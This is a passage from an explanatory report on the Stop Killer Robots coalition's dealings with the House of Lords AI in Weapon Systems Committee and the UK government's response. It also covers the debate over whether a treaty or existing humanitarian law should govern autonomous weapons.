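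Other members of the campaign testified in person, including Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, who spoke to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 8 June shows Lord Grocott pressing Moyes to name an existing weapon that should be banned. Moyes was not sure that any current weapon was clearly beyond human control. He considered loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop borderline cases, and said he would ban the automatic use of sentry guns against people on the Korean border, although nobody was using them that way. He did not want to ban missile defences. His answer made the proposal look more moderate, but also showed that much of it was aimed at future weapons.

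The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that on 29 June Lord Hamilton asked whether the campaign wanted Britain to give up all its autonomous weapons unilaterally. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who works with the campaign, and Taniel Yusef, who coordinates its work with technology developers, both said no. Hamilton had assumed that Stop Killer Robots "meant what it said on the tin". The name, which campaigners had told students in 2020 was meant to startle, had misled him about what they wanted.

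Yusef thought British policy had moved, but "not nearly enough", and asked who would decide what was context-appropriate and how anyone could verify it. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations who appeared with her, suspected that allies were making the government less resistant to a shared definition. Their influence would be another explanation for changes the coalition had sought.

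The committee published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. Several of its recommendations resembled the coalition's, and the government replied in February 2024.

| What campaigners wanted | What the Lords committee recommended | How the government replied |
|---|---|---|
| A definition close to other countries' | Definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused to adopt any official definition |
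| A treaty, including a ban on weapons that target people | An "effective international instrument" that prohibits weapons unable to comply with humanitarian law | Existing law is enough; talks should stay in the CCW |
| Meaningful human control | Human control at every stage, from design to deployment | Agreed, and said its policy already provides this |
| An annual list of funded research and budgets | Annual figures for defence spending on AI | Called this "extremely challenging" and promised to explore options |
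| More openness from the ethics panel | Publication of its membership, agendas and minutes | Promised to publish the membership and past minutes |

The government's concession on the ethics panel came closer than its other promises to something Drone Wars UK had long wanted. But the concession was small, and the Lords had asked for it directly. The annual list of research has not appeared, and in 2026 Drone Wars UK was still compiling its own.

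The committee's main recommendations, listed in the UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*, allow for either a binding treaty or non-binding measures to clarify existing law. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) therefore overstates the committee's position when it says the committee was unequivocally in favour of a treaty. In *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), Drone Wars UK judged the report "hardly radical". Not every committee member sympathised with the campaigners, and one dismissed some of the expert witnesses as "technical doom-mongers" in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

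Drone Wars UK also suggested that pressure from the committee might have helped persuade Britain to support a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. The committee did not publish its report until 1 December, so only its hearings could have had that effect. WILPF UK had also asked the government to support the resolution in its *Letter to the Prime Minister* (2023), but there is no evidence that campaigners influenced the vote. The resolution stressed the urgency of the problem, and Britain could support it without agreeing to a treaty.

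### Is existing law enough?

The government set out its case in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids using any weapon in a way that breaks its principles, whatever the technology. Britain also reviews new weapons for legality before using them, and the MoD said it would repeat a review if an update materially changed a weapon. The government argued that a treaty based on what a machine could do might ban a system that its users never allow to act autonomously. It also worried that hostile states would ignore such rules while using them to hold back responsible countries.

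In 2018 the coalition complained that the MoD's definition of autonomous weapons was too narrow to restrict anything. By 2024 the MoD had no official definition, and it was unusually frank about why it would not adopt one. One reason it gave was that campaigners pushing for a treaty tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it said would threaten British defence interests while Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

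In 2022 the government objected that a treaty would have to ban "undefined systems". UNA-UK finds this circular, because the purpose of negotiations would be to agree on definitions. It also notes that ministers wanted new domestic law for autonomous ships so that gaps in regulation would not hold back innovation, but argued that a treaty on autonomous weapons would harm legitimate research. Ships and weapons raise different problems, but the comparison undermines any general claim that regulation stifles technology.

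Burt objects that states reinterpret humanitarian law to suit themselves, and gives targeted killing by drone as an example. He thinks a treaty would clarify the grey areas and increase the consequences of breaking the rules. But a government willing to reinterpret existing law could also reinterpret a treaty, or refuse to join it. His argument about grey areas is more convincing. Humanitarian law requires the officer to distinguish military targets from civilians, but it does not set a maximum search area or a standard for how well the officer must understand the recognition software. The government leaves those decisions to its own weapons reviews, which UNA-UK points out are not transparent.

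Britain has been active in the UN talks but has not accepted the case for a treaty. In 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles on weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and joined 51 other states in a statement on human responsibility. It also agreed that the CCW's expert group should draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

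Support for a treaty has grown elsewhere. The coalition counted 69 states in favour in December 2021, and Burt counted 87 in April 2023. By the 2025 roundtable, more than 120 states were in favour and the UN General Assembly had taken up the issue, but Britain still held that the CCW was sufficient. UNA-UK's account of Britain's position predates the 2026 spending plans, so it does not show whether ministers have since changed their position at the UN.
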